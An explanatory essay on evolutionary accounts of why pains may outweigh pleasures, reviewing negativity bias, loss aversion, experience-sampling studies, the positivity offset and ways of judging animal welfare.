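# Evolutionary explanations for why bad experiences outweigh good ones

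## What it means for bad experiences to outweigh good ones

The worst pains seem to be worse than the best pleasures are good, and a number of biologists, economists and philosophers have looked to evolution for the reason. They argue that one fatal mistake harms an animal's prospects of leaving offspring more than taking any single opportunity can improve them, so the feelings that keep it from such mistakes had to become stronger than those that draw it towards opportunities. For example, a Thomson's gazelle that passes over a good patch of grass can eat somewhere else in an hour, but one that fails to run from a cheetah will never breed again. According to this argument, the gazelle's terror when chased therefore became far stronger than its pleasure in eating.

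*Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A burn has strongly negative valence, and a warm bath has mildly positive valence. *Fitness* is an individual's expected contribution to later generations, which biologists measure in surviving offspring or copies of a gene. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, so a gazelle with an even chance of leaving four offspring or none has a fitness of two. *Natural selection* is the unplanned process by which variants that raise fitness become more common over generations. It happens when individuals differ, their offspring partly inherit the differences, and some of the differences affect fitness.

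An animal can have high fitness without having a long or pleasant life. In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins points out that a gazelle that puts more of its food into muscle and long legs may escape predators but still leave fewer descendants than a slightly slower rival that puts more into producing young. Dawkins also imagines a forest in which every tree stops at ten feet. The trees would all catch as much light as before and use less energy growing trunks. But a single taller mutant would get extra light and spread, until every tree was spending energy on height that gained it nothing. If selection can leave a whole forest worse off, there is no reason to presume that it makes animals happy.

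Experiences that feel bad can even increase fitness. Pain is unpleasant, but the capacity to feel it helps people survive. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse writes in *What Good Is Feeling Bad?* (1991) that people who cannot feel pain usually die in early adulthood. Their joints fail because they don't feel the discomfort that would make them shift position, and they do not notice infections or appendicitis.

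### Four claims that share a word

"Bad experiences outweigh good ones" can mean at least four things. One is that the worst experiences are more intense than the best (*peak intensity*). Another is that a bad event affects attention, memory, learning or choice more than a good event of the same size (*negativity bias*), which psychologists have measured in several ways. A third is that animals feel bad more often than they feel good (*frequency*). A fourth is that the bad exceeds the good over a life or a whole population, when experiences are weighted by strength and duration (*total balance*). Whether the total balance is negative is a central question in welfare biology, a field named by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

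Writers easily slide from one of these to another. Harrington (2026), in *Evolution, Suffering, and the Moral Texture of Creation*, starts from research on threat detection and negativity bias, and within a paragraph describes a pattern in which bad states are often more frequent and longer lasting as well as more influential. The research Harrington describes there covers influence and how readily animals react to possible danger, but doesn't measure how much time anyone spends feeling bad. Counting the types of emotion can lead to a similar mistake. By one count that Nesse reports, there are twice as many negative emotions as positive ones, because threats come in many forms (predators, disease, exposure, exclusion from the group) and opportunities in only a few. People could have all these negative emotions and still feel them rarely.

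A hypothetical gazelle shows how far the claims can diverge. Suppose that it lives for 1,000 days and that its experiences can be compared and added on a single scale of valence, which is a large assumption.

| Experience | Hours in the whole life | Valence | Hours × valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing, resting, company | 8,000 | +1 | +8,000 |
| Hunger, heat, flies | 1,000 | −2 | −2,000 |
| Mating | 2 | +10 | +20 |
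| Narrow escapes | 5 | −60 | −300 |
| Being eaten | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| **Total** | **9,007.5** | | **+5,670** |

In this example, the gazelle's worst experience is ten times as strong as its best. The gazelle may also show a marked negativity bias, avoiding a waterhole for a month after one escape there, even though it has drunk there safely a hundred times. Yet it feels bad for only about one hour in nine, and in total its good experiences comfortably outweigh its bad ones.

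Changing the story can make the total negative. If the escapes and the death felt a little over seventeen times as bad, they would cancel everything else, so brief bad experiences can outweigh the rest of a life if they are intense enough. Dying young can also make the total negative, with no change in intensity. A calf that a predator kills after three such ordinary days has gained 18 and then loses 50, for a total of −32. A population with many such calves could have a negative total even though every adult in it has a good life.

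### Feelings as guides

All the evolutionary explanations depend on the assumption that feelings guide behaviour. If an animal's feelings affect what it does, and what it does affects how many offspring it leaves, then selection can act on inherited differences in feeling just as it does on differences in leg length.

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer gave the classic version of this argument. He described pleasure as a feeling that a creature tries to bring about and keep, and pain as one that it tries to end and keep away. If the members of a species enjoyed what injured them and were pained by what fed them, they would seek injury and avoid food, and the species would soon die out. In the species that survive, pleasure must therefore go, on average, with what sustains life and pain with what destroys it. There are exceptions, such as drunkards and gamblers, who enjoy what harms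 them. Spencer attributed these to circumstances that had changed faster than human feelings could adapt.

This argument explains which things feel good and which feel bad, but not how strong those feelings are. A species with enormous pleasures and only mild pains would pass Spencer's test, provided that each attached to the right things. Explaining why pleasures and pains differ in strength requires a further premise about how much is at stake on each side, which the core argument about the gazelle adds.

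Nesse (1999), in *The Evolution of Hope and Despair*, quotes Spencer's principle and draws predictions from it. Enjoyment should come from situations that raised fitness over evolutionary time, and sadness from situations that lowered it. Nesse's examples fit these predictions well enough. People enjoy good food, friends, sex and thriving children, and are saddened by the death of a child, the loss of a mate and humiliation. But the lists are informal, and Nesse remarks that it would be interesting to collect real emotional episodes and assess their likely effects on fitness.

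A further prediction is that people who lack these capacities should cope worse. An experiment by Bechara and colleagues bears on this prediction. They gave people a card game with two kinds of deck. One paid modest, steady sums, while the other paid more per card but occasionally brought a substantial loss, and was worse overall. Normal players began to favour the better deck before they could identify their own preference, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that tracks arousal, changed when they faced a risky choice. Patients with brain damage that disrupts emotion showed no such change, and did not use the best strategy even when they knew what it was. They seem to have had the knowledge but not the motivation to act on it. Nesse rightly cautions that nobody had checked how the patients would do if the more variable deck had been the better one. They may simply have been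 drawn to big payouts.

The assumption also concerns only why animals have a capacity for suffering at all. Nesse (2002), in *Why is life so full of suffering?*, insists that what causes a particular bout of suffering is a separate question. Many bouts arise because something has gone wrong in a life or a brain, so a capacity that is useful overall can still produce a lot of useless pain.

### Darwin's optimism and Schopenhauer's two animals

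Charles Darwin accepted that feelings guide animals and concluded that there is more happiness than misery among all beings that can feel. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), which he began writing in 1876, he judges that happiness "decidedly prevails", though he admits that this would be very difficult to prove.

Darwin gives two reasons for thinking that pleasure outweighs pain overall. First, if all the members of a species habitually suffered extremely, they would neglect to breed. Second, pain is well suited to making a creature guard against a great or sudden evil, but prolonged pain causes depression and "lessens the power of action". Pleasure can continue without these effects, and even stimulates an animal to do more. Darwin therefore thinks selection has made pleasure the habitual guide, including the pleasure of exertion, daily meals, company and family. He adds that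 many creatures "occasionally suffer much". Their lives would be much like that of the gazelle in the table, mostly mildly pleasant with some terrible moments. Darwin could fully accept the claim about peak intensity and still deny that the total balance is negative.

Darwin's first reason, that animals suffering badly would neglect to breed, places no limit on the suffering of animals that die before they are old enough to breed. His second reason is also less convincing for mild, useful misery than for agony. Hunger that makes an animal look for food probably raises its fitness, and Darwin lists hunger, thirst and fear among the feelings that guide animals' behavior. He also did not think that a surplus of happiness made the suffering unimportant. A page later, he counts the sufferings of "millions of the lower animals" as a strong argument against a benevolent creator.

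The best-known statement of the pessimist's case comes from the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. In *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, he invites anyone who holds that the pleasure in the world outweighs the pain, or at least balances it, to compare the feelings of two animals, one of which is eating the other.

Schopenhauer's image is persuasive about peak intensity but much weaker as an argument about the total. It compares one meal with one death, but the animal that dies has eaten many meals and dies only once. To get a negative balance, Schopenhauer relies on a different claim, that satisfaction is "negative", meaning that it is never more than the end of some want or pain. If that is right, the gazelle's 8,000 contented hours and its matings add nothing, and its life comes to −2,350. The cheetah hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on whether quiet contentment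 feels good or is merely the absence of feeling bad.

Schopenhauer is not entirely consistent on this point. In the same essay he praises animals for their placid enjoyment of the present, which sounds like more than relief. And although his comparison is between two animals, he thought that animals suffer less than people do, since they do not dread what is coming.

### Why the signal is felt

Even if feelings guide behaviour, it remains unclear why the guidance should feel like anything. In a Boing Boing piece (2011), Dawkins asks why the brain could not painlessly raise the equivalent of a little red flag to warn against doing something again. He tentatively answers that a brain torn between conflicting urges might "rebel" against so mild a signal. Nesse puts the question as "Why is pain painful?" and gives a similar answer. The warning has to take priority over whatever else the animal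 is doing, because few things affect fitness more than stopping damage to the body.

Both answers explain why the warning must be hard to ignore, but not why it must hurt. Nesse compares the body's defences to the oil-pressure light on a dashboard, which a foolish driver can disable by cutting the wire. An engineer could prevent the driver from ignoring the problem by adding a switch that stops the engine whenever the pressure falls. The warning would then have absolute priority, but no one would think the car was in pain. The card players also make it harder to explain why the warning must hurt, since some of their guidance was at work before they were aware of it.

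Pleasant feelings tend to accompany what benefits us, and unpleasant feelings what harms us. This is some evidence that feelings themselves affect behaviour. If they did not, natural selection could not have produced this match, and burns could just as easily have felt pleasant. But we would see the same match if feelings were simply certain brain processes, and selection had acted on those processes because of their effects.

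A narrower puzzle is why the signal should be bad. Vacchablogga's blog post *The evolution of pain* (2020) describes a creature that feels only degrees of pleasure, strong when its legs are sound and mild when they are broken. If it could compare outcomes and always chose the more pleasant one, it would look after its legs as carefully as any animal that feels pain. Vacchablogga speculates that early animals could not make such comparisons, and that pain pushes a creature out of its present state at once, without it having to imagine a better one. This may explain why animals feel pain as well as pleasure, but the post does not address why they feel anything at all.

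An evolutionary argument based on numbers of offspring can show, at most, that danger should influence behaviour more than opportunity does. To conclude that danger also feels worse than opportunity feels good, we must assume that experiences feel stronger the more they influence behaviour. That seems likely for human pain, since, as Nesse notes, patients with chronic pain find it almost impossible to ignore. It is much less certain for fish or wasps, which cannot report what they feel.

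## Negativity bias in attention, learning and choice

Much of what psychologists know about negativity bias comes from two reviews published in 2001. In one of them, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) argue that a bad event has larger and longer-lasting effects than a good event of the same size. They think good can still prevail overall, since many small good events can make up for one bad one.

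Some of their best evidence comes from diaries. Sheldon, Ryan and Reis found that people who had a bad day tended to have lower well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the day after. Wills and colleagues had married people report on their spouses' behaviour for two weeks. Unpleasant behaviour accounted for 65% of the variation in satisfaction that the researchers could explain and pleasant behaviour for only 25%, although pleasant acts were about three times as common.

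Other evidence in the review is weaker. The marriage researcher John Gottman proposed that a relationship will probably fail unless it has at least five good interactions for every bad one, and Baumeister and colleagues take this to suggest that bad interactions are about five times as powerful as good ones. But couples who are drifting apart probably quarrel more, so a low ratio may partly result from the relationship failing. A study by Brickman and colleagues found that lottery winners were no happier than other people about a year after winning, while people paralysed in accidents were less happy. But as Baumeister and colleagues admit, nobody can show that winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad.

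The review's method also favoured confirming examples. A keyword search for "good" and "bad" would have been impractical, so the reviewers wrote to a mailing list of social psychologists and started their search from the roughly 100 replies. They also looked for counterexamples, but people asked about an effect will mostly remember studies that found it.

### Four forms of the bias

The other review, Rozin and Royzman's *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), distinguishes four things that other writers tend to treat as one.

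*Negative potency* means that a bad event has more impact than a good event of the same objective size. For example, Bloom and Price found that in American presidential elections, economic downturns reduced the vote for the president's party, while upturns had almost no effect.

*Steeper negative gradients* means that bad things get worse faster as they approach than good things get better. In 1948 Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food at the end of an alley, and how hard they pulled away from a place where they had received shocks. As the rats got closer, the pull away from the shock rose more steeply than the pull towards the food. The psychologist Neal Miller offered a deflationary explanation for such results, which was that a rat is about equally hungry wherever it stands in the alley, but its fear depends on how close it is to where it was shocked.

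*Negativity dominance* means that a mixture of good and bad is worse than the sum of its parts. A cockroach that briefly touches a delicious meal ruins it, but no food is delicious enough to make a plate of cockroaches appetising. Rozin and Royzman also give the example of someone for whom losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good. If that person does both on the same day and ends up feeling worse off, that is dominance, because the larger win already makes up for the greater potency of the loss.

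*Greater negative differentiation* means that people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Rozin and Royzman listed 31 words for kinds of physical pain but could find only 14 for pleasure, even after consulting erotic literature.

These effects need not have a common cause. A rich vocabulary for pain might help a patient talk to a doctor without making the pain stronger. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that psychologists should reject the general principle that the negative has more causal power than the positive, and suggests looking at narrower hypotheses instead. An author of the 2001 review defends the principle in the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, saying that it holds when all else is equal and that researchers have looked for genuine exceptions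 but found none.

Outside a few cases such as money, it is very hard to tell when good and bad events are otherwise equal. Rozin and Royzman also report apparent exceptions. When people judge someone's ability, they give more weight to an outstanding success than to a failure. Weak good and bad stimuli together tend to produce a mildly positive reaction, and the bad ones dominate only when both are strong. Corns seems to be right that the evidence doesn't establish a single law, though several of the narrower effects may still be real.

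### Attention and bodily reactions

Hansen and Hansen asked people to find the odd face out in a crowd. People found an angry face among happy ones faster than a happy face among angry ones, and a bigger crowd hardly slowed their search for the angry face. This suggested that people have a built-in detector for threats, but Purcell, Stewart and Skov later showed that the pictures of angry faces contained stray dark patches, which may have caught people's eyes instead.

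Pratto and John ran a more careful test, in which people had to name the colour of the ink a word was printed in. People were slower when the word described a bad trait than when it described a good one, which suggests that the bad words held their attention. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for how extreme and how common the traits were. In *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain*, Ito, Larsen and colleagues (1998) found a larger electrical response in the brain to negative pictures than to positive ones, although the pictures were equally probable, extreme and arousing.

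Neither experiment can show that the bias is innate. The pictures were equally likely to appear in the laboratory, but the participants had lived for decades in a world where, for most of them, bad events were rarer than good ones.

If the bias is part of human nature, it should at least appear in many cultures. For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) measured the heart rate and skin conductance of 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents as they watched BBC news stories. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that negative stories produced higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates on average, but the difference was not significant in every country, and individuals varied a great deal.

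The effect was also small. A story that was one standard deviation more negative raised the change in skin conductance by 0.042 standard deviations in the first second of the story, and the effect shrank after that. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated the skin-conductance test with 97 people in the Netherlands. They used four of the original stories, about a burned town in Peru, food shortages in Niger, gorillas released into the wild and an 11-year-old film-maker. The effect was 0.019, less than half the original. Dubèl and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for the original finding because the two estimates don't differ significantly, which is fair, but the new estimate doesn't differ significantly from zero either.

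Even a universal bias could be learned, if people everywhere have similar experiences. For example, *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults' Mental Health* mentions that members of a community who feel threatened by conflict and uncertainty may come to expect bad news and look out for it. It also reports a *positivity* bias in older adults.

Rozin and Royzman suggest that if the negativity bias evolved to protect an individual's chances of having children, aversion to losses might change with age as those chances decline. A positivity bias in older people would fit this prediction. But Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann, who studied several hundred customers of a car manufacturer, found that older people were more averse to losses. Rozin and Royzman also point out that grandparents can help their grandchildren survive. The evolutionary theory could therefore accommodate either result, which makes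 it less convincing.

### Learning from bad experiences

The strongest evidence for an inherited bias comes from how animals learn about food. A rat that feels sick once after drinking something sweet will usually avoid that taste afterwards. Rats normally take much longer to learn to like a food, although Sclafani and Nissenbaum sometimes got them to do so in one trial with a particular carbohydrate.

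As is usual in such comparisons, the good and bad events may not be equally strong. Rozin and Royzman say there is no accepted way to make a bout of nausea as bad for a rat as a portion of carbohydrate is good, so perhaps the rats learn faster from nausea only because it is stronger.

A better test is which innate reactions experience can reverse. One bout of sickness can turn a rat against sugar, which it naturally likes. Yet when experimenters spent months trying to get animals to like bitter or irritating foods, they almost completely failed. Rozin and Schiller found that even in a Mexican village where animals regularly ate spicy leftovers, the animals never came to prefer chili, while nearly all the people over the age of about five did. Since the animals had plenty of opportunity to learn, something inherited was probably stopping them. But they may have inherited a specific aversion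 to bitter and burning tastes, many of which signal poison, rather than a general tendency to give bad things more weight.

The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March suggested a mechanism, the hot stove effect, that explains why fears last so long, which rapid learning about danger does not. It needs no bias. Suppose an animal visits two waterholes, both safe 99 times out of 100, and meets a lion on its first visit to one of them. If it then stays away, it never gets the safe visits that would correct its impression. If it had instead formed too good an opinion of a waterhole, it would keep going back and soon discover its mistake. An animal that weighs good and bad experiences equally will therefore still end up with more mistaken fears than mistaken hopes.

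### Losses and gains of money

Good and bad events are much easier to match in size when they are gains and losses of money. *Loss aversion* means weighting a loss more heavily than an equal gain when choosing. The idea is central to *prospect theory*, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. The loss aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is the weight given to a loss divided by the weight given to an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means they count equally.

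Take a coin flip that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. On average the player gains $25. If value rises in proportion to money and the two outcomes get equal decision weights, the gamble is worth

½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100.

For years economists used a λ of 2.25, which Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992 from 25 graduate students making choices without real payment. In *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 papers and got a mean of 1.955. The version they published in 2024 gives a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. With a λ of 1.955, the coin flip is worth 75 − 97.75 = −22.75, so a typical participant would turn it down.

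That range makes the number look more certain than it is. The middle estimate in the data is only 1.69, as a few very high ones pull up the mean. After allowing for other differences between studies, Brown and colleagues predict that unpublished papers would report about 1.7, which may mean that researchers or journals prefer large effects. Walasek and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the original data behind 19 estimates, using one model for all of them, and got 1.31. The choice of estimate decides what the player should do:

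| Estimate | λ | Win needed to accept a 50% risk of losing $100 | Takes the $150 coin flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | $225 | No |
| Brown and colleagues, mean | 1.955 | $195.50 | No |
| Brown and colleagues, unpublished papers | about 1.7 | about $170 | No |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | $131 | Yes |

Writers often cite a large replication of prospect theory as further support for loss aversion. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 questions from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the results for 16 of the 17 in the pooled data, but 77% of the effects within countries were smaller than in the original study.

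This is impressive, but it provides little evidence about loss aversion. One of the main effects they tested is the *reflection effect*: people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble for a larger one, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. These choices are between two gains or between two losses. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies them all and doesn't change which option people prefer, so only gambles that mix gains and losses can reveal loss aversion.

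### Is loss aversion real, and is it old?

David Gal and Derek Rucker argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that the evidence does not show that losses generally have more impact than gains. They think many supposed examples come from inertia. People usually ask for more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get the same mug, which Rozin and Royzman call perhaps the purest example of loss aversion. But keeping the mug requires no action, so inertia could also explain the gap. Inertia could likewise keep someone from swapping a coin for an identical one, even though the swap involves no loss.

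Inertia could also affect gambling experiments, since a person who turns down a bet keeps what they have. Ert and Erev (2013) found that people are more likely to act as loss aversion predicts when the safe option is presented as the status quo. They found the same when the stakes are high, which inertia alone doesn't obviously explain.

Mrkva and colleagues (2020) defended loss aversion with data from more than 17,000 people in five samples, though they found it was weaker in people with more education and more knowledge of what they were choosing. But in representative surveys of about 3,000 Americans, Chapman and colleagues (2024) found that around half gave gains at least as much weight as losses, and many took bets that would lose them money on average. In student samples, only about a quarter of people gave more weight to gains, so laboratory studies seem to have overstated how common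 loss aversion is.

Loss aversion can also change within a single experiment. Many experiments offer possible gains of up to $40 and possible losses of up to $20. Walasek and Stewart (2015) found the usual loss aversion with these ranges. Loss aversion disappeared when they made the ranges equal, and reversed when they made the range of losses wider than the range of gains. They argue that people judge an amount by how it ranks among the others they have seen. With the usual ranges, a $20 loss is the largest loss on offer, while a $20 gain is near the middle of the gains.

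If that is right, some of the measured coefficient comes from the experimenters' choice of numbers. Some could also come from ordinary life. If people experience many small losses and a few large gains, such as a month's purchases and a salary, they would learn to treat a given loss as relatively large without inheriting that tendency.

Monkeys might help to settle how old loss aversion is, because they don't normally use money. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for pieces of apple. One trader showed a monkey one piece and half the time added another. A second trader showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys chose the first trader about 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that loss aversion may go back to a common ancestor of capuchins and humans.

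Silberberg and colleagues (2008) offered a simpler explanation. Taking a piece away uses up time, so the monkeys may just have been avoiding the trader who kept them waiting. Their experiments with monkeys and people supported this. The Chen group later found that capuchins take more risks when payoffs look like losses, but this is the reflection effect again and does not show that losses weigh more than gains.

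The capuchin results are therefore a weak basis for claiming an ancient instinct, and few others exist. Of the 185 studies in Brown and colleagues' data, one used monkeys. Brown and colleagues also mention a study by De Martino and colleagues, which found no loss aversion in two people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. This suggests that loss aversion depends partly on emotion. But the amygdala is also involved in learning, so the finding doesn't show whether the aversion is inherited.

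### Good things are more common and more alike

The most developed alternative to an evolved bias comes from the psychologists Christian Unkelbach, Hans Alves and Alex Koch, in *Negativity Bias, Positivity Bias, and Valence Asymmetries* (2020). They attribute much of the difference in how people process good and bad information to the world itself, where good things are more common than bad things and more similar to one another. The next section covers the separate question of how often people feel good or bad.

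Good things are more alike because there is often one way for something to be right and several ways for it to be wrong. A bath, for example, can be too hot or too cold. Good things are therefore closer together in memory than bad things, a difference Unkelbach and colleagues call *density*.

Density explains some results that would not be predicted by a simple theory of threat detection, in which the mind always gives priority to danger. In many experiments, people recognise positive words as positive faster than they recognise negative words as negative. According to the density explanation, people process a positive word faster because many similar ideas surround it. This similarity also makes positive words easier to confuse with one another, so negative words often stand out better in memory. The long list of words for pain also makes sense if there are more kinds of pain to describe.

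Rarity also partly explains why bad evidence counts for more. If most people are honest most of the time, you learn more about someone from one lie than from one true statement. The results on ability support this explanation, because outstanding performances are rare and count for more than poor ones. A mind that pays attention to whatever is unusual would produce both patterns, whereas an inherited rule that bad always matters more would make poor performances count for more.

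Density and rarity do not explain everything. Pratto and John found that bad traits held people's attention even after allowing for how common the traits were. Rarity is even less able to explain why a cockroach spoils a meal it touches, since rare delicacies don't purify one. Disgust at contamination looks more like a special defence against germs, which multiply after the briefest contact and have no good counterpart. Young children seem to lack this disgust and will accept food that horrifies their parents, but that does not rule out an evolved cause, since evolved traits such as teeth can also appear after birth.

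Evolution still plays a part in this alternative. Baths can be too hot or too cold because humans evolved bodies that work only within a narrow range of temperatures, and good events are common partly because animals seek them out. But in this account natural selection only has to provide needs and an ability to learn, without building in any extra weight for bad events.

### Weight in a decision and strength of feeling

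A loss aversion coefficient measures how much weight people give losses relative to gains when they make choices, so even a firmly established coefficient of 2 would not mean that losing $100 feels twice as bad as winning $100 feels good. For example, a homeowner who buys fire insurance every year gives a possible fire a lot of weight, but may feel nothing while doing so.

When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine gaining or losing the same sum, people expected the loss to upset them more than the gain would please them. Kermer and colleagues (2006) compared such expectations with how people felt when they actually gambled. Losing hurt less than the players had predicted, largely because they quickly found excuses for it. Losses outweighed gains mostly in the players' forecasts, so someone could be strongly loss averse because they are wrong about how they will feel.

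Whether people rate losses as more intense than gains also depends on how researchers ask. McGraw and colleagues (2010) found that losses seemed more intense when people compared the two directly on a common scale, but the difference tended to disappear on scales that ran from very bad to very good. People may judge a loss by comparing it with other losses, so "quite bad" and "quite good" may not stand for equal amounts of feeling.

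Different measures gave very different results in the Dutch news experiment. On a nine-point scale, participants rated the negative stories an average of 2.6 points from the midpoint towards the unpleasant end, and the positive stories 2.3 points towards the pleasant end. These ratings are almost symmetrical, although McGraw's warning applies to this kind of scale. Participants also reported that the positive stories aroused them more (6.5 points, against 4.8 for the negative ones). What they reported had almost no correlation with their skin conductance, which Dubèl and colleagues take as a sign that the two measure different things. If so, skin conductance is a poor measure of how intense a feeling is.

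None of these experiments involves anything like the worst pain or the greatest pleasure. The steeper negative gradients that Rozin and Royzman describe suggest that the imbalance might grow as events become more extreme. If so, small bets and news clips would understate it. But Rozin and Royzman call the evidence for these gradients minimal. The clearest evidence is how hard Brown's rats pulled, which measures how much the shock affected their behaviour but doesn't show how it felt.

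## How often people and animals feel good or bad

Psychologists measure how often people feel good or bad by *experience sampling*, in which a phone or pager prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. Asking people to look back is less reliable because, as *Measuring affect dynamics* explains, they give too much weight to the last moments and the most intense ones when they rate a past experience. If bad moments tend to be the most intense, people looking back would overestimate how often they had felt bad.

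Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet (2015), in *Emotions in Everyday Life*, used a free phone app to collect 65,721 reports from 11,572 people, nearly all of them French. The app asked whether they were feeling any of nine positive emotions, such as joy, hope and pride, or any of nine negative ones, such as anxiety, guilt and disgust. People reported only positive emotions 41% of the time, only negative ones 16% of the time, both 33% of the time, and neither 10% of the time.

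Trampe and colleagues found that people felt something positive 74% of the time and something negative 49% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. They conclude that people feel positive emotions over 2.5 times as often as negative ones, but that ratio leaves out moments when people felt both. Joy was the most common emotion, at 35%, and anxiety was third, at 29%.

These figures measure only how often people felt good or bad, so they don't show which outweighed the other overall. The app recorded whether an emotion was present but not how strong it was, so a passing worry counted the same as terror. If purely negative moments were on average more than about 2.6 times as strong as purely positive ones, the bad would outweigh the good in those moments despite being rarer. The app probably also missed many of the most intense experiences, since users could skip prompts and few people would answer one during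 sex or while passing a kidney stone.

A smaller study, *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, measured how strongly people felt different emotions. For two weeks, participants answered up to seven prompts a day, rating each emotion from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a large extent"). Across 10,667 reports, happiness averaged 2.05, sadness 1.34, fear 1.12 and anger 1.11. On average, people felt somewhat happy and hardly afraid or angry, though averages this close to 1 could still include a few hours of intense fear or anger.

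Surveys about life as a whole give similar results. Diener and Diener (1996) tabulated average ratings of happiness and life satisfaction on scales from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral, and most were between 5.5 and 8. They also considered whether people exaggerate their happiness when an interviewer asks about it aloud. Experience sampling partly addresses this problem, since people probably find it easier to record a bad mood on a phone than to admit it to a stranger. Diener, Kanazawa and colleagues (2015), in *Why People Are in a Generally Good Mood*, report that people in almost every nation feel mildly good when nothing much is happening, even those who live in extremely difficult circumstances.

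### The positivity offset

Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999), in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, treat this mild good mood as part of a wider tendency called the *positivity offset*. They propose that the brain assesses a thing's good and bad aspects in partly separate channels. When there is little or nothing to react to, the positive channel is slightly more active. As events get stronger, the negative channel's response rises faster, which is their version of the negativity bias.

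As an invented example of how the two tendencies combine, suppose that a good event of size *x* produces a positive feeling of 2 + 0.5*x*, and a bad event of the same size produces a negative feeling of 1 + 0.8*x*. The good feeling is stronger for events of size 1 (2.5 against 1.8), but the bad feeling is stronger for events of size 10 (9 against 7). The two are equal at a size of about 3.3.

If a day has twenty good events and twenty bad ones of size 1, plus one of each of size 10, the good feelings add up to 57 and the bad ones to 45, even though the worst moment was stronger than the best. With only the two large events, the bad feelings would outweigh the good. In this model, the balance depends on how often large events happen, so the same person's life could be good overall in quiet times but bad during a war.

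Ito, Cacioppo and Lang tested the model by having people rate 472 pictures. As predicted, positive pictures got stronger ratings than negative ones when arousal was low, and weaker ratings when arousal was high. But they used the arousal ratings to measure each picture's strength as a stimulus. Arousal is itself a reaction, so the test compares reactions with each other rather than with the objective size of an event.

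Cacioppo and colleagues suggest that the offset evolved because it encourages exploration. An animal that meets something new is usually wary at first, and the wariness fades if nothing bad happens. Without some inclination to approach, the animal would then have no reason to go closer and would never learn whether the thing was good to eat. A slight attraction to unfamiliar things makes the animal investigate, and a strong reaction to danger makes it retreat if the thing turns out to be harmful. People seem to have this slight attraction. Gardner found that they formed mildly positive impressions of strangers from neutral information, and even of unfamiliar fish and insects.

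Diener, Kanazawa and colleagues suggest instead that the resting state feels good because good moods improve fertility and health and encourage useful behaviour such as creativity. But healthy people also have more reason to be in a good mood, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The exploration theory does not by itself explain why the resting state should feel good either, since an animal that found boredom slightly unpleasant would also explore.

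### Trading agony against bliss

Some researchers have tried to compare extreme bliss with extreme suffering by asking people how much of one would outweigh the other. In one online survey, respondents considered a population in which some people experience the best bliss imaginable and the rest the worst suffering imaginable. They thought at least 72% would have to be in bliss to outweigh the suffering of the other 28%, or about 2.6 people in bliss for each one suffering.

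The respondents' answers don't necessarily mean that the worst suffering is about 2.6 times as intense as the greatest happiness, because they may have thought the two equally intense and still given priority to people in agony. Brian Tomasik raises this ambiguity in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* with the example of "necklacing", in which the killers set fire to a petrol-filled tyre around the victim. Tomasik feels strongly that no amount of happiness could make up for such a death, which could be because extreme suffering is more intense than any happiness or because it matters more morally. Only the first would be a fact about feelings that evolution could explain.

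People are also usually comfortable when they answer these questions. Medical Xpress (2011) describes experiments in which participants kept an arm in either ice water or room-temperature water while judging how painful it would be to be held in a freezing cell. Those in ice water judged the cell to be worse. Respondents in an online survey probably underestimate extreme pain, as the room-temperature group seems to have done, and they may underestimate extreme pleasure as well.

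Choices about real pain are not much more consistent. In *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, people traded brief pains against money, and the price they put on a given level of pain shifted with the range of rewards on offer. Loss aversion changes similarly with the range of gambles. People don't seem to have a fixed exchange rate between pain and reward, so a ratio from a single survey deserves little trust.

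### Judging how an animal feels

Animals cannot answer questions about how they feel, so researchers use indirect measures. In a *preference test*, they let an animal choose between two pens or two foods, or measure how hard it will work to get one of them. But an animal may work for something it does not enjoy. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, describes rats on amphetamines that frantically pressed a lever for sugar pellets but showed no sign of enjoying them more than before. In another experiment, researchers stimulated rats' motivational systems, and the rats ate large amounts of food while their faces showed dislike.

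Shriver argues that suffering, unlike pleasure, always comes with a desire for it to stop. If so, avoiding something is better evidence of suffering than approaching it is of pleasure, so preference tests will detect suffering more reliably than pleasure.

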